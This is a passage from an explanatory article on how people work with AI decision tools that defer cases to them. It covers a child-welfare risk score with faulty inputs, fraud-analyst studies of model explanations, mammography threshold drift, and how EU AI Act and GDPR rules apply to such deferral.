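All of these systems also depend on thresholds set using older scans. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a trial run of Google's mammography software at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service, in which its output did not affect patients' care. The new scans differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting. When a system hands cases over to people, a shift like this could change how many cases they receive and how hard those cases are, without changing the message beside each case.

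### A child-welfare hotline with some wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the county's records. For reports with the highest estimated risk that a child will be removed from home, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

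The county later discovered that a technical fault had produced wrong scores. For example, some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values. Most of the errors were small. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

Workers had started to use the tool. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterward 71%. But they still declined to investigate 34% of the reports labelled mandatory, and 43% of those wrongly labelled mandatory.

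Workers departed even more from scores that were too low. When the score shown was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated reports that should have had the mandatory label about as often whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The workers also had information from the call, which the model did not use, and they could open the same records the model used and see the correct values. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that new staff who have always had a score might not do as well.

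These results do not show that workers noticed the errors. Suppose a family has a long history with the agency, but the fault sets it to zero and the score comes out as 12 instead of 19. A worker who sees three earlier investigations in the file may decide to investigate without suspecting that the score is wrong. The results also compare workers' decisions with the score the model should have given, which can itself be a poor guide to the child's safety. Some evidence does suggest that the decisions were good. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

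The fault was also unusually easy to work around, because the right information was one click away. When a model defers a case because the records are ambiguous, opening them may not help.

The tool showed no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think one might have exposed the fault, since a worker could have seen "no earlier reports" listed for a family she knew. Or workers might have trusted the explanation and stopped opening the records, making them more likely to miss children at risk. The data cannot show which effect an explanation would have had.

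The analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues also leaves out the reports most like deferred cases, the 7.5% for which the tool withheld the score because it had too little information.

### Fraud analysts and the choice of baseline

A large online retailer uses a fraud-detection model that scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves purchases below 500 and rejects those above 617. It defers the roughly 15% in between, and analysts review nearly all of them. Two studies tested explanations on past purchases from this deferred group, with the same three professional analysts.

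Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, showed the analysts the transaction alone, then the transaction with the model's score, then the transaction with the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six facts that had most influenced the score, with those pointing toward fraud in red and those pointing away from it in green. The researchers used three feature attribution methods in turn to produce these lists.

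Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the test under more realistic conditions in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning Methods*. The earlier sample was half fraud, but they used about 15%, the rate in the retailer's own review pile. They also let analysts pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work. They added two groups of cases with fake explanations, one listing random facts and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

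They measured success in money as well as accuracy. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, their measure is

$$\text{regret} = \frac{3F + 0.8B}{4L},$$

where $F$ is the total value of the frauds that analysts approved, $B$ is the value of the honest purchases they blocked, and $L$ is the value of all honest purchases. A missed fraud of $100 therefore counts as a loss of $300, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraud. Blocking an honest $100 purchase costs $80 on average, since some customers pay another way and most come back. The factor of 4 includes what an honest customer is expected to spend later.

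| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Regret, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 77% | 79 | 9.5% |
| Transaction and score | 51% | 82% | 51 | 8.9% |
| Both, with a real explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 58–67 | 9.7–11.6% |
| Both, with random facts | | 83% | 56 | 9.0% |
| Both, with irrelevant facts | | 81% | 62 | 9.7% |

In the 2021 study, explanations seem to have added between 6 and 9 points of accuracy compared with showing the score alone, although this was not statistically significant. But analysts were 2 to 5 points less accurate with the score and an explanation than with the transaction alone. This matches the calculation for group C, where an explanation offsets part of the harm from showing the model's answer, but showing neither would have been better.

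In the 2022 study, the score did not make the analysts' decisions worse, so the explanations had no harm to correct. They did not significantly improve any measure of correctness, and they slowed the analysts down. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones.

The mix of cases may explain much of the disagreement. Analysts who are used to seeing mostly honest purchases will approve most of them, and in 2021 they caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds. Approving most purchases lowers accuracy far more when half of them are fraudulent than when 15% are.

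Accuracy is a poor measure in the realistic sample too. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any group. But if frauds and honest purchases had the same average value, their regret would be about 13%, worse than any of the analysts' results. The score raised accuracy by five points but hardly reduced regret, because analysts who had it approved more honest purchases without catching more frauds.

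The times also need some care, because they include a 600-second penalty for each purchase that an analyst passed to a senior colleague. Analysts passed on 5.9% of purchases without a score and 2.2% with one. That difference accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds that the score saved.

Analysts were sure of their decisions in 27% to 36% of cases when they saw real explanations, compared with 24% when they saw only the score. But they did not pass significantly fewer cases to a colleague, and their decisions were no better. A bank that evaluated the explanations by asking analysts how sure they were would have wrongly concluded that the explanations improved decisions.

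The 2022 study could have missed a modest benefit or harm, because each group of 500 purchases included only about 75 frauds. The analysts also saw the displays in a fixed order, with the fake explanations last, and by then they may have learned to ignore the lists. Every explanation was about the model's score, so the study did not test evidence about the purchase itself. In interviews, the analysts said the lists helped them find where to look. They suggested putting the relevant details first on the screen and showing how the highlighted facts related to their past decisions.

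### What the law asks for

European law deals separately with the person who decides and the person affected by the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers the person who decides. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article mentions interpretation tools, but it does not require heat maps or any other particular form of explanation, or evidence that an explanation makes decisions more accurate.

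Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organization bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers only uses listed in the Act. Credit scoring is listed, with an exception for detecting financial fraud. Mammography software normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, and Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason.

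Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and specific laws. If an organization relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

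Under deferral, Article 22 mainly concerns the cases the model keeps. In the earlier loan example, the model automatically refuses an applicant with 4 points and passes one with 5 points to a loan officer. The second case falls outside Article 22 only if the officer makes a real decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the displayed score may therefore come under Article 22 for the cases they handle too.

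The AI Act has applied in general since August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. According to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to systems embedded in products. Credit scoring belongs to the first group, and diagnostic software would normally belong to the second.

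The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, does not postpone Article 86, so on paper the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk are postponed, so it is unclear how much anyone can use the right before December 2027. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

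In the loan example, the officer and the applicant need different explanations. Before she decides, the officer needs to know that the model defers applications with between 5 and 7 points, how often its leaning has been right in that range, and that the missed payment is worth checking. If she refuses the loan, the applicant needs to know that the model passed the case on without deciding it, and why the officer said no. A list of the facts behind the model's score would not be enough, because the officer may have refused for a reason that was never in the model's input. The bank therefore has to record the officer's reasons as well as the model's output if it is to explain the refusal honestly.
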